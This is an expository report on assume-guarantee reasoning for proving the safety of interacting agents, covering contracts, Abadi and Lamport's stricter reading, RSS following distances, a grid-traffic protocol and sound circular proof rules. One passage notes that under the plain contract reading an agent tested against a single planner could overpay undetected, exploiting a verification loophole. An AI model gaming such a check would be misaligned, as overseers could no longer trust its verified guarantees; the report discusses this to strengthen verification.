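# Assume-guarantee reasoning for the safety of many interacting AI systems

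## What is being proved, and why it is done agent by agent

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a system of interacting parts is safe by examining the parts one at a time. For each part, the prover shows that it behaves acceptably as long as the other parts behave as assumed. The prover then combines these results into a statement about the whole system. Computer scientists developed the method from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s for concurrent programs, meaning programs that run at the same time and share memory or exchange messages. Groups of AI systems raise the same difficulty, since whether one does harm often depends on what the others do.

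In this report, an agent is any component that observes and acts in a shared environment, whether a program, a trained policy or a language model with tools. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that an agent uses to pick its next action.

Suppose two agents handle a company's bank account. A planner writes payment orders, one at a time, into a slot that only it can write to and both agents can read. A payer reads the slot and sends exactly the amount it finds there. The company wants to know that no payment above €10,000 will ever leave the account.

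### States, steps and traces

A state assigns a value to every variable in the system. Here the variables are the order in the slot, the last payment sent, and whatever each agent keeps in its own memory. A step is a pair of successive states. A trace is the sequence of states in one run of the whole system, and a state is reachable if it occurs in at least one trace the system can produce. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) bases its theory on the same notions. It treats a run that stops as repeating its last state forever, so every trace is infinite and one definition covers all runs.

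The modeller chooses how much happens in one step. If reading the slot and sending the money are a single step, nothing can happen between them, but if they are two steps, the planner may replace the order in between.

Taken alone, each agent allows the set of all traces in which its own variables start and change as its program or policy permits. It does not restrict anything else. The planner's set includes traces in which money leaves the account for no reason, because the planner has no control over payments. The payer's set includes traces in which the slot holds an order for a billion euros. An agent that chooses at random allows every trace that its choices could produce.

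When agents run together, only traces that all of them allow can happen, so their composition is the intersection of their separate sets of traces. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, prove this for processes that move in lockstep. For processes that move at their own pace, they cite Abadi and Lamport (1995), *Conjoining Specifications*, where a system's specification is the conjunction of its components' specifications, and the same result holds under some reasonable restrictions. Adding an agent can only remove traces, so if every trace allowed by one agent, such as the planner, has some property, every trace of the joint system has it too.

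Under this definition, a prover can "prove" the system safe by writing contradictory descriptions of its agents. Suppose that whenever a variable x is 0, one agent's description requires x to be 1 in the next state and another agent's description requires it to stay 0. No next state satisfies both, so the intersection may be empty, and an empty set of traces has every property. Namjoshi and Trefler exclude such cases by assumption, but anyone judging a real safety argument has to check that they do not arise.

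### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "No payment above €10,000 ever leaves the account." Any violation shows after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "The payer eventually pays every order." No finite run can refute this, because however long an order has waited, the payer might still pay it later.

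In Lamport's exact definition, a trace satisfies a safety property if and only if every finite beginning of the trace satisfies it. A trace that violates the property therefore has a shortest beginning that violates it, and the violation first occurs at the last state of that beginning. Nothing that happens later can repair the violation, because every continuation still contains the bad beginning.

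This makes safety much easier to prove than liveness. The prover only has to show that no step can be the first to cause the bad thing, which is the idea behind inductive invariants. It also makes it possible to trace a failure to an agent, though the agent that takes the violating step may not be the one at fault. If the planner writes an order for €50,000 and the payer sends the money, the payer took the step that broke the property. But the planner had already broken its guarantee, and the payer did what it was supposed to do with the orders it received. A breach here therefore means that an agent fails to meet its guarantee while its assumption still holds.

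A proof of safety does not show that a system does anything useful. Lamport notes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Two agents that never pay anyone, for example, never overpay. Liveness properties rule out such idleness, but only weakly, because a program that will "eventually" finish might take a billion years. Where delay is dangerous, a deadline is often a better requirement. "The payer pays every order within 24 hours" is a safety property if the state includes a clock, because a violation can be detected as soon as the time is up.

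### Why checking the whole system fails

For a small system, the obvious method is to enumerate the reachable states and look for a bad one. Model checkers, programs that explore all possible runs of a finite system, do this automatically. But the state space generally grows exponentially with the number of parallel processes, which Grumberg and Long (1994) call the state explosion problem.

A joint state specifies a local state for every agent, so a system of 20 agents with 50 local states each has 50²⁰ joint states, or about 10³⁴. Realistic agents have far more than 50 local states. Even so, a computer that examined a billion joint states per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to examine them all, some twenty million times the age of the universe. Some of these states may be unreachable, and modern checkers represent large sets of states by compact formulas instead of listing them.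 This makes it possible to check larger systems, but there is still a limit. Namjoshi and Trefler observe that for large systems even the compact representation of two processes together may be infeasible.

Testing does not solve this problem, because what a concurrent system does can depend on the order in which its parts act. The same inputs can lead to different runs, and tests cover a tiny fraction of them. Lamport warns that a concurrent program that has run correctly for years can start to fail often after a small change to the hardware, the operating system or the other programs on the machine.

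Now suppose that each agent has a 10-state summary of what it needs to know about the other 19. Checking one agent against its summary involves at most 50 × 10 = 500 combinations, so checking all 20 involves at most 10,000. A twenty-first agent adds at most 500 more, whereas it would multiply the joint state space by 50. The saving depends entirely on the summaries being small and true.

### The triple and the simplest proof

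The basic statement of the method has three parts: under assumption A, agent M guarantees G. The usual notation is {A} M {G}. It means that every trace which M allows and which satisfies A also satisfies G. If T(M) stands for the set of traces that M allows, and each property stands for the set of traces that satisfy it, the statement becomes

T(M) ∩ A ⊆ G.

The pair of A and G is the agent's contract. Let M₁ be the planner and M₂ the payer. Let H be the property that the slot never holds an order above €10,000, and G the property that no payment above €10,000 leaves the account. The prover establishes two triples, in which "true" is the assumption that every trace satisfies:

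- {true} M₁ {H}: the planner guarantees H, whatever the payer does.
- {H} M₂ {G}: the payer guarantees G, provided that H holds.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together guarantee G without any assumption. Any trace of the composition is a trace of M₁, so it satisfies H. It is also a trace of M₂, and since it satisfies H, it satisfies G. In symbols, T(M₁) ∩ T(M₂) ⊆ H ∩ T(M₂) ⊆ G. The prover never has to examine a joint state of the planner and the payer.

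Namjoshi and Trefler state the argument for a chain of n processes, with an intermediate property between each process and the next, and prove it sound by adding one process at a time. In this ordered proof, each agent relies only on agents whose guarantees the prover has already established, so reliance never forms a loop. Many real agents depend on each other in both directions, and circular proofs need more than this argument to be sound.

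The ordered rule shows which guarantees survive a breach. If the planner writes an order for €50,000, the triple {H} M₂ {G} is still true, but it no longer applies because H is false, and the company has no assurance about payments. If the payer malfunctions instead, H still holds, because the planner's guarantee assumed nothing about the payer. A breach removes the support for the guarantees of every agent that relies on the failed one, directly or through others, but the rest of the proof still holds. A breach at the start of the chain therefore affects the most guarantees.

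The model can also contain unstated promises. The planner guarantees H only because no other program can write to the slot. If a third program gains write access, the planner's description no longer fits the system, even though the planner behaves as before. Lamport gives the example of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which can produce wrong answers if the operating system changes its variables midway.

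The prover has to find H. A suitable H exists whenever the conclusion is true, because the prover can use the complete description of M₁. Namjoshi and Trefler use this choice to show that the ordered rule can prove every true conclusion, and they concede that it makes the result somewhat trivial. It also saves no work, since checking M₂ against a complete description of M₁ amounts to checking the joint system. A useful H keeps what M₂ needs and drops nearly everything else about M₁.

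Researchers have disagreed about whether such an H is worth looking for. Lamport (1997), in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, concluded that compositional reasoning is of little use once the underlying mathematics is made explicit. In his 2025 book, he grants that splitting a proof reduces the work when the components' promises are much simpler than the components. But he expects it to complicate proofs of properties like mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use a resource such as a printer at the same time, because no one can divide that requirement into parts that each only one process could violate. His objection is strongest when a single prover has a full mathematical description of every component, which is seldom the case when the agents come from several makers.

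### Where the method comes from

The triple descends from Tony Hoare's 1969 rules for proving statements of the form {P} S {Q}. Such a statement means that if P is true before program S runs, Q is true when S finishes. Hoare's rules dealt with one program running alone. *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) extended them to programs that run in parallel and share variables. The prover first proves each process correct as if it were running alone, writing down what must be true before and after each statement, and then checks that no statement in another process can make any of these assertions false.

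In Owicki and Gries's smallest example, a variable x starts at 0, one process adds 1 and the other adds 2, each in a single indivisible step. The proof cannot assert that x = 0 just before the first process adds 1, because the other may already have added 2. So it asserts only that x is 0 or 2 before this step and 1 or 3 after it. For the other process, x is 0 or 1 before its step and 2 or 3 after it. Four short checks show that neither process can falsify the other's assertions, and the only final value that fits both is 3. Owicki and Gries's insight was to compare each process with the other's *proof*, a fixed text, instead of considering every way the two runs might interleave. However, the check needs the code and the finished proof of every process. Jones (2016), in *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)*, criticizes the method because the check comes only after the components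 exist.

*A proof method for cyclic programs* (Francez and Pnueli, 1978) made a process's dependence on others part of its specification. It dealt with programs that run indefinitely, whose correctness can't be defined by their results when they finish, and introduced "interface predicates". *A Proof System for Communicating Sequential Processes* (Apt, Francez and de Roever, 1980) explains these as pairs of an assumption, which a process must make about its surroundings to function properly, and a commitment, which it offers in return. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) did the same for processes that communicate only by messages, and showed how to prove the network's guarantee from those of its parts. The parts' guarantees must together imply the network's guarantee. They must also imply each part's assumption, when combined with whatever the network may assume about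 the outside world.

Cliff Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) returned to shared variables and extended specifications so that a developer could deal with interference before writing the code. In his rely-guarantee method, a specification has four parts. Two are Hoare's conditions on the start and the end. Jones added a rely condition, which limits the changes others may make while the process runs, and a guarantee condition, which limits the changes the process itself may make. Both added conditions are relations between the state before a change and the state after it, for instance "x may rise but never fall". One process is compatible with another if its guarantee condition implies the other's rely condition, and developers can check this without reading each other's code.

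In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Pnueli proposed reasoning about programs in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". In 1985 he used it as the common language for writing assumptions and guarantees. Filippidis and Murray (2018), in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, single out two advances in the 1985 work. It removed the need for an explicit time variable in specifications, and it made it possible to reason about liveness, using a method that works in stages, where each stage can use only properties from earlier ones.

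### When the agents are learned

The earlier work all assumed that someone could read the program. A trained network's weights describe it completely, but no one can read off from them which traces it allows. The triple still has a meaning for such an agent, because it refers only to a set of traces, but the usual way of proving it is unavailable. Proof is even harder if the planner is a language model that picks its words by sampling, because without restrictions on the sampling almost every text has some small chance of appearing. Taken literally, {true} M₁ {H} is then false, because the model can write an order for any amount, even if it would rarely write one that violates H. A proof needs either something outside the model that enforces H or a weaker claim about probabilities.

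Prose instructions do not specify an agent's behaviour precisely enough. Lamport remarks that the only description of another program's behaviour, apart from its code, is likely to be imprecise prose. He also counts unanticipated behaviour of the environment among the serious sources of error in concurrent programs. With a language model, the reader has only the prose to rely on, because the code does not help either.

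Training also changes the agent. A new version of the planner is a new M₁, and the old evidence for H does not carry over to it. Because the proof is divided into contracts, the payer's triple remains valid as long as H stays the same, and only the planner needs checking again. A proof about the joint system would have to be redone after every update to any agent.

Finally, the agents may come from different makers. According to Filippidis and Murray, one benefit of modular design is that an engineer can give each subsystem to a different contractor, who then needs only the contract. Makers of AI agents may not want to show each other their models. In that case they cannot use the check of Owicki and Gries, but they can use something like Jones's. The payer's maker can prove {H} M₂ {G} without ever seeing the planner. But the maker cannot tell from the contract whether the planner really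 guarantees H, and the company's money depends on that guarantee.

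## Writing a contract for each agent

A developer who never sees the other agents knows them only through their contracts, so whether the separate proofs fit together depends on how those contracts are worded. Whoever writes a contract first decides which variables the agents share and which agents may change them, then writes the assumption and the guarantee.

### Variables, assumptions and guarantees

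In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport sort an agent's variables into outputs, which only the agent changes; inputs, which it reads and others change; and internal variables, which no other agent can access. In the bank example, the slot is an output of the planner and an input of the payer, and the last payment is an output of the payer. This determines what each agent is responsible for, because only a step that changes an agent's outputs can break that agent's guarantee. The payer cannot sensibly guarantee that the slot never holds an order above €10,000, because it cannot stop the planner from putting one there. If two agents can change the same variable, such as the text of a shared file, the modeller needs a separate rule that attributes each step to one of them.

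Abadi and Lamport show where assumptions come from with two processes that compute the greatest common divisor of a and b by repeated subtraction. One subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. In a realistic implementation, the first process copies b into its own memory and subtracts the copy in a later step. If b changed in between, the process would subtract an outdated number. So it has to assume that b does not change while a is larger than b. The other process meets this assumption because it changes b only when b is larger. The assumption leaves out everything else about the other process, since none of it matters to the first.

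How much an agent must assume depends on what it guarantees. Suppose the payer reads the slot in one step and sends the money in the next. It can guarantee that it always pays the order currently in the slot only if it assumes that the planner doesn't change the slot between the two steps. The €10,000 limit requires it to assume only H, the property that no order exceeds €10,000, because even an outdated order was within the limit.

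People who write contracts tend to leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) names incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use as a recurring reason designs go back and forth between manufacturers and suppliers. Typical omissions are failure modes and failure rates, interference through shared resources, and boundary conditions.

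Even a complete contract can go wrong in two ways. First, the assumption may be too strong for the other agents to meet. Suppose the payer's maker proves that the payer is safe as long as no order exceeds €5,000, but the planner guarantees only a limit of €10,000. Even if the proof is correct, an order for €8,000 releases the payer from its guarantee. This error is tempting because a stronger assumption makes the maker's own proof easier. In the extreme case, no trace satisfies the assumption, and every agent meets the contract. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract compatible if it has at least one legal environment, and consistent if it has at least one legal implementation. Checking for these properties excludes only the extreme cases, and the €5,000 contract would pass.

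Second, the guarantee may be too weak to imply the global property. Suppose the payer guarantees that its total payments never exceed the total of the orders it has received. After two orders of €8,000, it may then send a single payment of €16,000. The company has made a payment above its limit even though both agents have kept their contracts. Misra and Chandy's two checks for networks of processes catch both errors.

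### Two readings of "if A then G"

Let the payer's assumption A be that no order exceeds €10,000, and let its guarantee G be that no payment exceeds €10,000. The following trace has four steps, after which nothing changes.

| Step | What happens | A so far | G so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The slot is empty | holds | holds |
| 1 | The planner writes an order for €8,000 | holds | holds |
| 2 | The payer sends €12,000 | holds | broken |
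| 3 | The planner writes an order for €9,000 | holds | broken |
| 4 | The planner writes an order for €50,000 | broken | broken |

On the plain reading, a contract is an ordinary implication about the whole trace. The planner's mistake at step 4 makes A false, so "if A then G" is true and the payer has kept its contract. This holds even though the payer overpaid at step 2, before the planner had done anything wrong.

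Abadi and Lamport require G to hold at least one step longer than A. For every n ≥ 0, if the first n states satisfy A, the first n + 1 states must satisfy G. The plain implication must also be true, but this adds something only if G contains a liveness requirement. In the table, the first two states satisfy A, so G must hold in the first three. It fails in the third, so the payer breaks its contract at step 2. When n = 0, G must hold in the first state whatever the other agents do.

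The extra step matters when agents act simultaneously. If the planner writes the order for €50,000 in the same step that the payer sends €12,000, A and G fail together. A contract that required G only while A holds would excuse the payer. Under Abadi and Lamport's reading, the payer still breaks its contract, which is right because it could not yet have seen the bad order. If each step changes the outputs of at most one agent, A and G cannot fail together and the extra step makes no difference.

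In a note on *Conjoining Specifications*, Lamport recalls that he and Abadi had used the plain form in an earlier paper. They replaced it because it allows traces like the one in the table, and the new form let them simplify and strengthen their results. The same agents meet a contract under either form. An agent could exploit the plain form only if it knew in advance that the others would break A, and Abadi and Lamport argue that it cannot know this because it does not control them.

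That argument presupposes that the payer must keep its contract with every possible planner. If a tester runs the payer with only one planner, and that planner happens to make a mistake late in every run, no trace will violate the plain reading, however often the payer overpays before the mistake. An agent that profits from making others fail also has more reason to use the loophole.

The plain reading also causes trouble for anyone who monitors a running system. After step 2, an observer cannot yet say that the payer has broken its contract, because the planner may still make a mistake later. No finite run can establish a breach, so the implication from A to G is generally not a safety property, even though A and G both are. On the stricter reading, the contract is a safety property, and the observer can report a breach at step 2.

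### Replacing and combining agents

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) treats a contract as a pair of sets of traces, A and G. An environment for the contract is anything whose traces all satisfy A. An agent M implements the contract if M combined with any such environment satisfies G. This amounts to the triple {A} M {G} under the plain reading.

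Since G matters only on traces that satisfy A, adding all other traces to G doesn't change which agents implement the contract. The enlarged guarantee is G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of traces that violate A. Incer and colleagues call a contract written this way canonical, and compare and combine contracts only in this form.

A contract (A, G) refines another contract (A′, G′) if every environment of the second is an environment of the first, and every implementation of the first is an implementation of the second. For canonical contracts, this means

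A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

One agent may replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Suppose a payer assumes H and guarantees P, the property that no payment exceeds €10,000. A new payer that handles orders up to €20,000 and still never pays more than €10,000 can replace it. A payer that never pays more than €5,000, provided that no order exceeds €5,000, cannot replace it even though its limit is lower, because the planner may write an order for €8,000, and then this payer's guarantee no longer holds.

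Putting the guarantees in canonical form shows that a payer that assumes H and guarantees to pay exactly what the slot contains is also an acceptable replacement. Its guarantee alone does not imply P, because the slot might contain any amount. But when the slot contains more than €10,000, H is false and neither contract requires anything. In canonical form, the new guarantee is therefore a subset of the old one.

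To combine two contracts, Incer and colleagues look for the smallest contract, in the order of refinement, that meets three conditions. Any two implementations of the parts must together implement the whole. Any implementation of the first part, together with any environment of the whole, must be an environment for the second part, and the same must be true with the parts exchanged. They credit this principle to Abadi and Lamport. For canonical contracts the result is

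guarantee: G₁ ∩ G₂
assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The outside world must meet both agents' assumptions, except on traces that the agents' own guarantees exclude. In the bank, the planner assumes nothing and guarantees H, while the payer assumes H and guarantees P ∪ ¬H. Their joint guarantee is H ∩ P, and their joint assumption is H ∪ ¬(H ∩ P), which every trace satisfies. Together, the planner and payer therefore guarantee both limits without assuming anything about the outside world, the same result we got from the ordered rule.

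Refining the contract of one agent always refines the contract of the whole system. A maker can therefore improve an agent without consulting the other makers, as long as the new contract refines the old one.

Another operation, the quotient, gives the contract for a missing agent. Suppose the company wants P without any assumption and already has the payer. The planner's contract must then guarantee H and may assume P ∪ ¬H, which is what the payer guarantees. No weaker contract would be enough. A company can use the quotient to calculate what to demand from a supplier, although for realistic agents the resulting formula may be far too large to read.

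The joint guarantee is weaker when the two agents rely on each other. If the planner guarantees H only if P holds, and the payer guarantees P only if H holds, together they guarantee only that H and P both hold or both fail. A trace on which both agents overstep their limits satisfies both "if P then H" and "if H then P". Excluding such traces requires the stricter reading and a separate proof that reasoning from mutual assumptions is sound.

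### Following distance as a contract

For cars in a single lane, the effect of these choices can be measured in metres. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at the car-technology company Mobileye. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind.

Each car controls its own acceleration, and both can observe the gap and the speeds. The rear car assumes that the front car never brakes harder than a fixed limit and never drives backwards, and guarantees not to hit it under that assumption. To keep the guarantee, the rear car follows a "proper response" whenever the gap becomes unsafe. For a reaction time ρ, it may accelerate at no more than a set rate. It must then brake with at least a set force until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it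 is stopped and the gap is unsafe, it must not start moving.

A gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision by responding this way even in the worst case that the assumption allows. In that case, the front car brakes as hard as it may, while the rear car accelerates as much as it may during the reaction time and then brakes as gently as it may. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, a the rear car's maximum acceleration, b its minimum braking, and B the front car's maximum braking. The safe gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

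d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative.

Let both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

- During the reaction time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
- While braking, it covers another 21²/(2 × 4) ≈ 55.1 m.
- The front car stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.

The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end.

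Now suppose the front car can actually brake at 10 m/s². It stops within 20 m, and the rear car, which followed every rule, is 5 m too close. In the worst case it hits the stationary front car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. The rear car has not breached its contract, because its assumption had already failed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold in this case, and that the rear car cannot know exactly how hard the front car can brake.

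The rear car could stay safe without the assumption, but it would have to leave its full stopping distance of 65.4 m in case the front car stopped instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it prevents a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the limits, which would make the assumption part of the rules for every driver.

A car that promises not to slow down faster than 8 m/s² must also avoid hitting the car ahead, because a crash would stop it much faster than that. Its promise to the car behind therefore depends on keeping a safe gap, which depends on the car ahead keeping the same promise, and so on up the lane to the first car. On a crowded ring road there is no first car, so the dependence is circular.

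The choice of guarantees also matters, because some duties can conflict. Under RSS, a car can work out its proper response to each other car separately and then obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would no longer work if cars had one more plausible duty, to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. A car in the middle might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

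When two cars approach each other in the same lane, each can guarantee only its own braking, and it takes both guarantees together to ensure that they will not collide. With the same reaction time and acceleration, and at least 4 m/s² of braking from each car, the safe gap at 20 m/s is about 131 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no accidents, a situation they call "utopia". For a single car among others, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from hitting it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will always follow the rules exactly, but describes RSS as useful for formalizing who is responsible for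 an accident.

### What later work found in the RSS contract

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the RSS formula misses collisions that happen while both cars are still braking. If we swap the braking limits in the example, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more and the front car at 4 m/s² or less, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car has the shorter stopping distance. But the front car slows down while the rear car is still reacting, so the rear car would hit the front car before its own better brakes could help. The corrected formula, which also accounts for the moment when the speeds are equal, gives a safe gap of about 1.9 m.

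The 2017 proof used the condition that the rear car's minimum braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, but the stated result omitted it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) lists this condition among the explicit preconditions of its model and proves, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars in the same lane do not collide under RSS. The proof's central claim is that the rear car's stopping point always stays behind the front car's.

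Their model lets each car choose any acceleration that RSS permits. A particular controller makes one choice each time, so its traces are a subset of the model's and the safety proof also applies to it. Strauss and Mitsch used this relationship, called refinement, to extend the proof to controllers compiled into Python. They also derived monitors that check, while a car is driving, whether the model allows each observed change. If it does not, the proof no longer covers what the car is doing. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) instead formalized the obligations and permissions in RSS, without the equations of motion, so that one can derive their logical consequences.

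No proof can supply the right numbers, however. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why the limits are uncertain. Most vehicles cannot brake harder than about 10 m/s², but some owners fit better brakes and tyres. The rear car's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. Slopes, curves and ice change how hard a car can brake, sometimes while it is braking. If the rear car in the example could brake at only 2 m/s² while the front car still managed 8, the safe gap would grow from 40.4 m to 95.5 m. Nobody would want to use a car that applied a single worst-case limit in all conditions.

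Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many narrow regions with strict limits, and to prove safety separately in each. Each proof assumes that the car has correctly recognised the region it is in. That assumption is still uncertain, but the uncertainty now lies outside the proof, where one can try to estimate the probability that the assumption holds.

### A contract that every car must follow

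RSS does not guarantee that cars reach their destinations. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) designed a protocol for cars on a grid of streets that guarantees safety and, in light traffic, progress. The journal version presents the protocol as a "behavioral contract", a set of explicit assumptions about how all agents make decisions.

Every car must always have a safe backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. In each time step, a car ahead moves before a car behind. No car may take an action that causes a collision or leaves any car, itself included, without a safe backup plan. If a car's intended lane change conflicts with another car's intended action, the two compare how long each has gone without making progress. The car that has waited longer wins, and identity numbers break ties. A car that receives a lane-change request and loses must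 carry out its backup plan.

Cai and colleagues prove that if all cars start with safe backup plans and follow the protocol, no two cars ever collide. The proof holds only if messages between cars arrive without error, traffic lights govern every intersection, and roads have at most two lanes in each direction.

The guarantee of progress is much narrower. Cars can block each other in a loop, each waiting for the next to move. To rule this out, Cai and colleagues require fewer than M − 1 cars in the whole network, where M is the number of grid points in its smallest loop, not counting intersections. If that loop has 40 points, the theorem covers at most 38 cars, however large the city is. They call the condition conservative, and their simulations support this. They ran 100 simulations of 250 time steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the condition allows, and saw no collisions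 or deadlock. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations on a straight road, and 36% and 43% on two city grids. New cars kept entering during the runs, so some of the others may not have had time to arrive.

The two contracts differ most in which guarantees still hold after a breach. Under RSS, a car's guarantee not to hit the car ahead depends on that car's conduct and, through it, on the cars further up the lane, so a reckless driver elsewhere does not affect it. The safety theorem of Cai and colleagues assumes that every car complies, so if a single car changes lanes without checking, the theorem no longer guarantees the safety of any car. Many cars might still be safe, but showing this would take a new proof. Cai and colleagues have not extended the protocol to imperfect sensors, pedestrians or cyclists, so on an ordinary street the theorem's assumption would be false from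 the start.

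## When agents may rely on each other's promises

A prover can show that cars in a single lane are safe by starting with the first car and working back through the queue. A four-way crossing has no first car to start from, because each driver relies on the drivers from the other roads to keep out of the way, and they rely on that driver to do the same. The prover must either redesign the crossing so that reliance runs in one direction or find a sound form of circular argument.

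Methods for training learning agents differ on whether agents may depend on each other in a loop. The training algorithm in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) builds a graph of which agents depend on which, stops with an error if the graph contains a loop, and otherwise trains the agents in order of dependence. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows loops and justifies them with a fixed-point calculation. An ordered proof is not always possible. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant computer networks. Its computers need synchronized clocks to agree on which of them belong to the working group, and they need to know the group to synchronize their clocks.

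### Why the obvious rule fails

Suppose the planner in the bank example starts to handle recurring bills. It still writes new orders within the limit, but sometimes it copies the amount of the payer's last payment into the slot. Then H, the property that no order exceeds €10,000, depends on P, the property that no payment does. P depends on H as before. The prover can show

{P} M₁ {H}
{H} M₂ {P}

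and would like to conclude that H and P both hold. But, as with any two contracts that rely on each other, the triples also allow traces on which both properties fail.

*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) states the general form of this inference and remarks that it is circular. *An Abstract Account of Composition* (Abadi and Merz, 1995) writes it as a proof rule and calls it unsound. In an extreme case from *Conjoining Specifications*, every assumption and every guarantee is "false", the property that no trace has. Every agent meets such a contract, so the rule would prove that any two agents together satisfy "false", which is impossible.

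The conclusion can be false even if every agent behaves as designed. Suppose four cars reach a crossing at the same moment and each gives way to the car on its right. Each car will cross if the car on its right crosses. All four statements are true, but no car moves because each is waiting for another. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a paper on recovering from such deadlocks, notes that they can happen even when the cars' cooperation protocols work properly.

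### Two agents that copy each other

Mutual reliance sometimes leads to a true conclusion. *Conjoining Specifications* shows the difference between cases where it does and cases where it doesn't, using two agents and two registers, c and d, both starting at 0. One agent repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. If they move in lockstep, each copies the value from the previous step.

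Suppose one agent promises that c is always 0 and the other promises that d is always 0. Each agent keeps its promise if the other does, and both registers stay at 0 forever.

Now suppose one agent promises instead that c eventually equals 1, and the other that d eventually equals 1. Each agent keeps its promise if the other does, because a 1 in either register appears in the other after one step. But neither register ever equals 1, so both promises are false, even though the programs and the form of the argument are the same as before.

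"Always 0" is a safety property, so a violation happens at a definite step. The first agent to write anything other than 0 would violate its contract, because the other agent had kept its promise until then. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, and Abadi and Lamport describe violations of it as "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant". Neither agent is the first to break its promise, so neither contract rules out the failure.

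### The sound rule

A sound rule has to make this order in time explicit. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, did so by letting the prover assume one promise only up to step t − 1 when proving another at step t. Namjoshi and Trefler express this with an operator that they read as "constrains". For two conditions q and p,

q ▷ p

means that p holds at every step i for which q held at all steps before i. The start has no earlier steps, so p must hold there unconditionally. If q is true at steps 0 and 1 and false at step 2, then p must be true at steps 0, 1 and 2, and after that it may be anything. This is the stricter reading of a contract, in which the guarantee outlasts the assumption by one step.

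Let g₁ and g₂ be the promises of two agents, each a condition on the current state. The rule for two agents is:

{true} M₁ {g₂ ▷ g₁}
{true} M₂ {g₁ ▷ g₂}
Therefore, M₁ and M₂ together keep g₁ and g₂ true at every step.

For the registers, g₁ is "c = 0" and g₂ is "d = 0". The register c starts at 0, and if d was 0 at all earlier steps, the agent can only have copied zeros into c. The same argument works for d, so the rule proves that both stay at 0. The rule also works for the planner and the payer if each uses only amounts from earlier steps. At the start, the slot is empty and no payment has left the account. After that, a copied order equals an earlier payment, and a payment equals an earlier order, so neither can be the first to exceed the limit.

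The rule correctly fails for "eventually 1". If g₁ is "c equals 1 now or later", the agent must prove at the start, without any help, that c will equal 1, which it cannot do.

Namjoshi and Trefler's general version, which they call C1, covers n promises g₁, …, gₙ and an assumption f about the outside world. For each promise gᵢ, the prover chooses two sets of promises:

- Δᵢ contains the promises that the proof of gᵢ may use at earlier steps. Any promise may be in it, including gᵢ itself.
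- Θᵢ contains the promises that the proof may use at the current step. A promise gⱼ may be in it only if j ≺ i, where ≺ is a fixed order without loops.

The prover also chooses a group of agents M(i) that is smaller than the whole system, usually just the agent that makes the promise, and shows

{f} M(i) {Δᵢ ▷ (if Θᵢ then gᵢ)}.

Here Δᵢ and Θᵢ each stand for the condition that all promises in that set hold. If the prover shows this for every i, all the promises hold at every step of every trace of the whole system that satisfies f.

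To prove this, suppose that some trace of the whole system satisfies f but breaks a promise.

1. Let k be the first step at which any promise is false. Several promises may fail at that step. Among them, choose a promise gₘ such that no other failing promise comes before it in the order ≺.
2. Every promise in Θₘ comes before gₘ in the order, so all of them hold at step k. Since gₘ is false there, "if Θₘ then gₘ" is false at step k.
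3. A trace of the whole system is also a trace of every group of agents within it, so it satisfies what the prover showed for M(m). By the definition of ▷, "if Θₘ then gₘ" can be false at step k only if some promise in Δₘ was false at an earlier step.
4. But k is the first step at which any promise is false. This is a contradiction, so no such trace exists.

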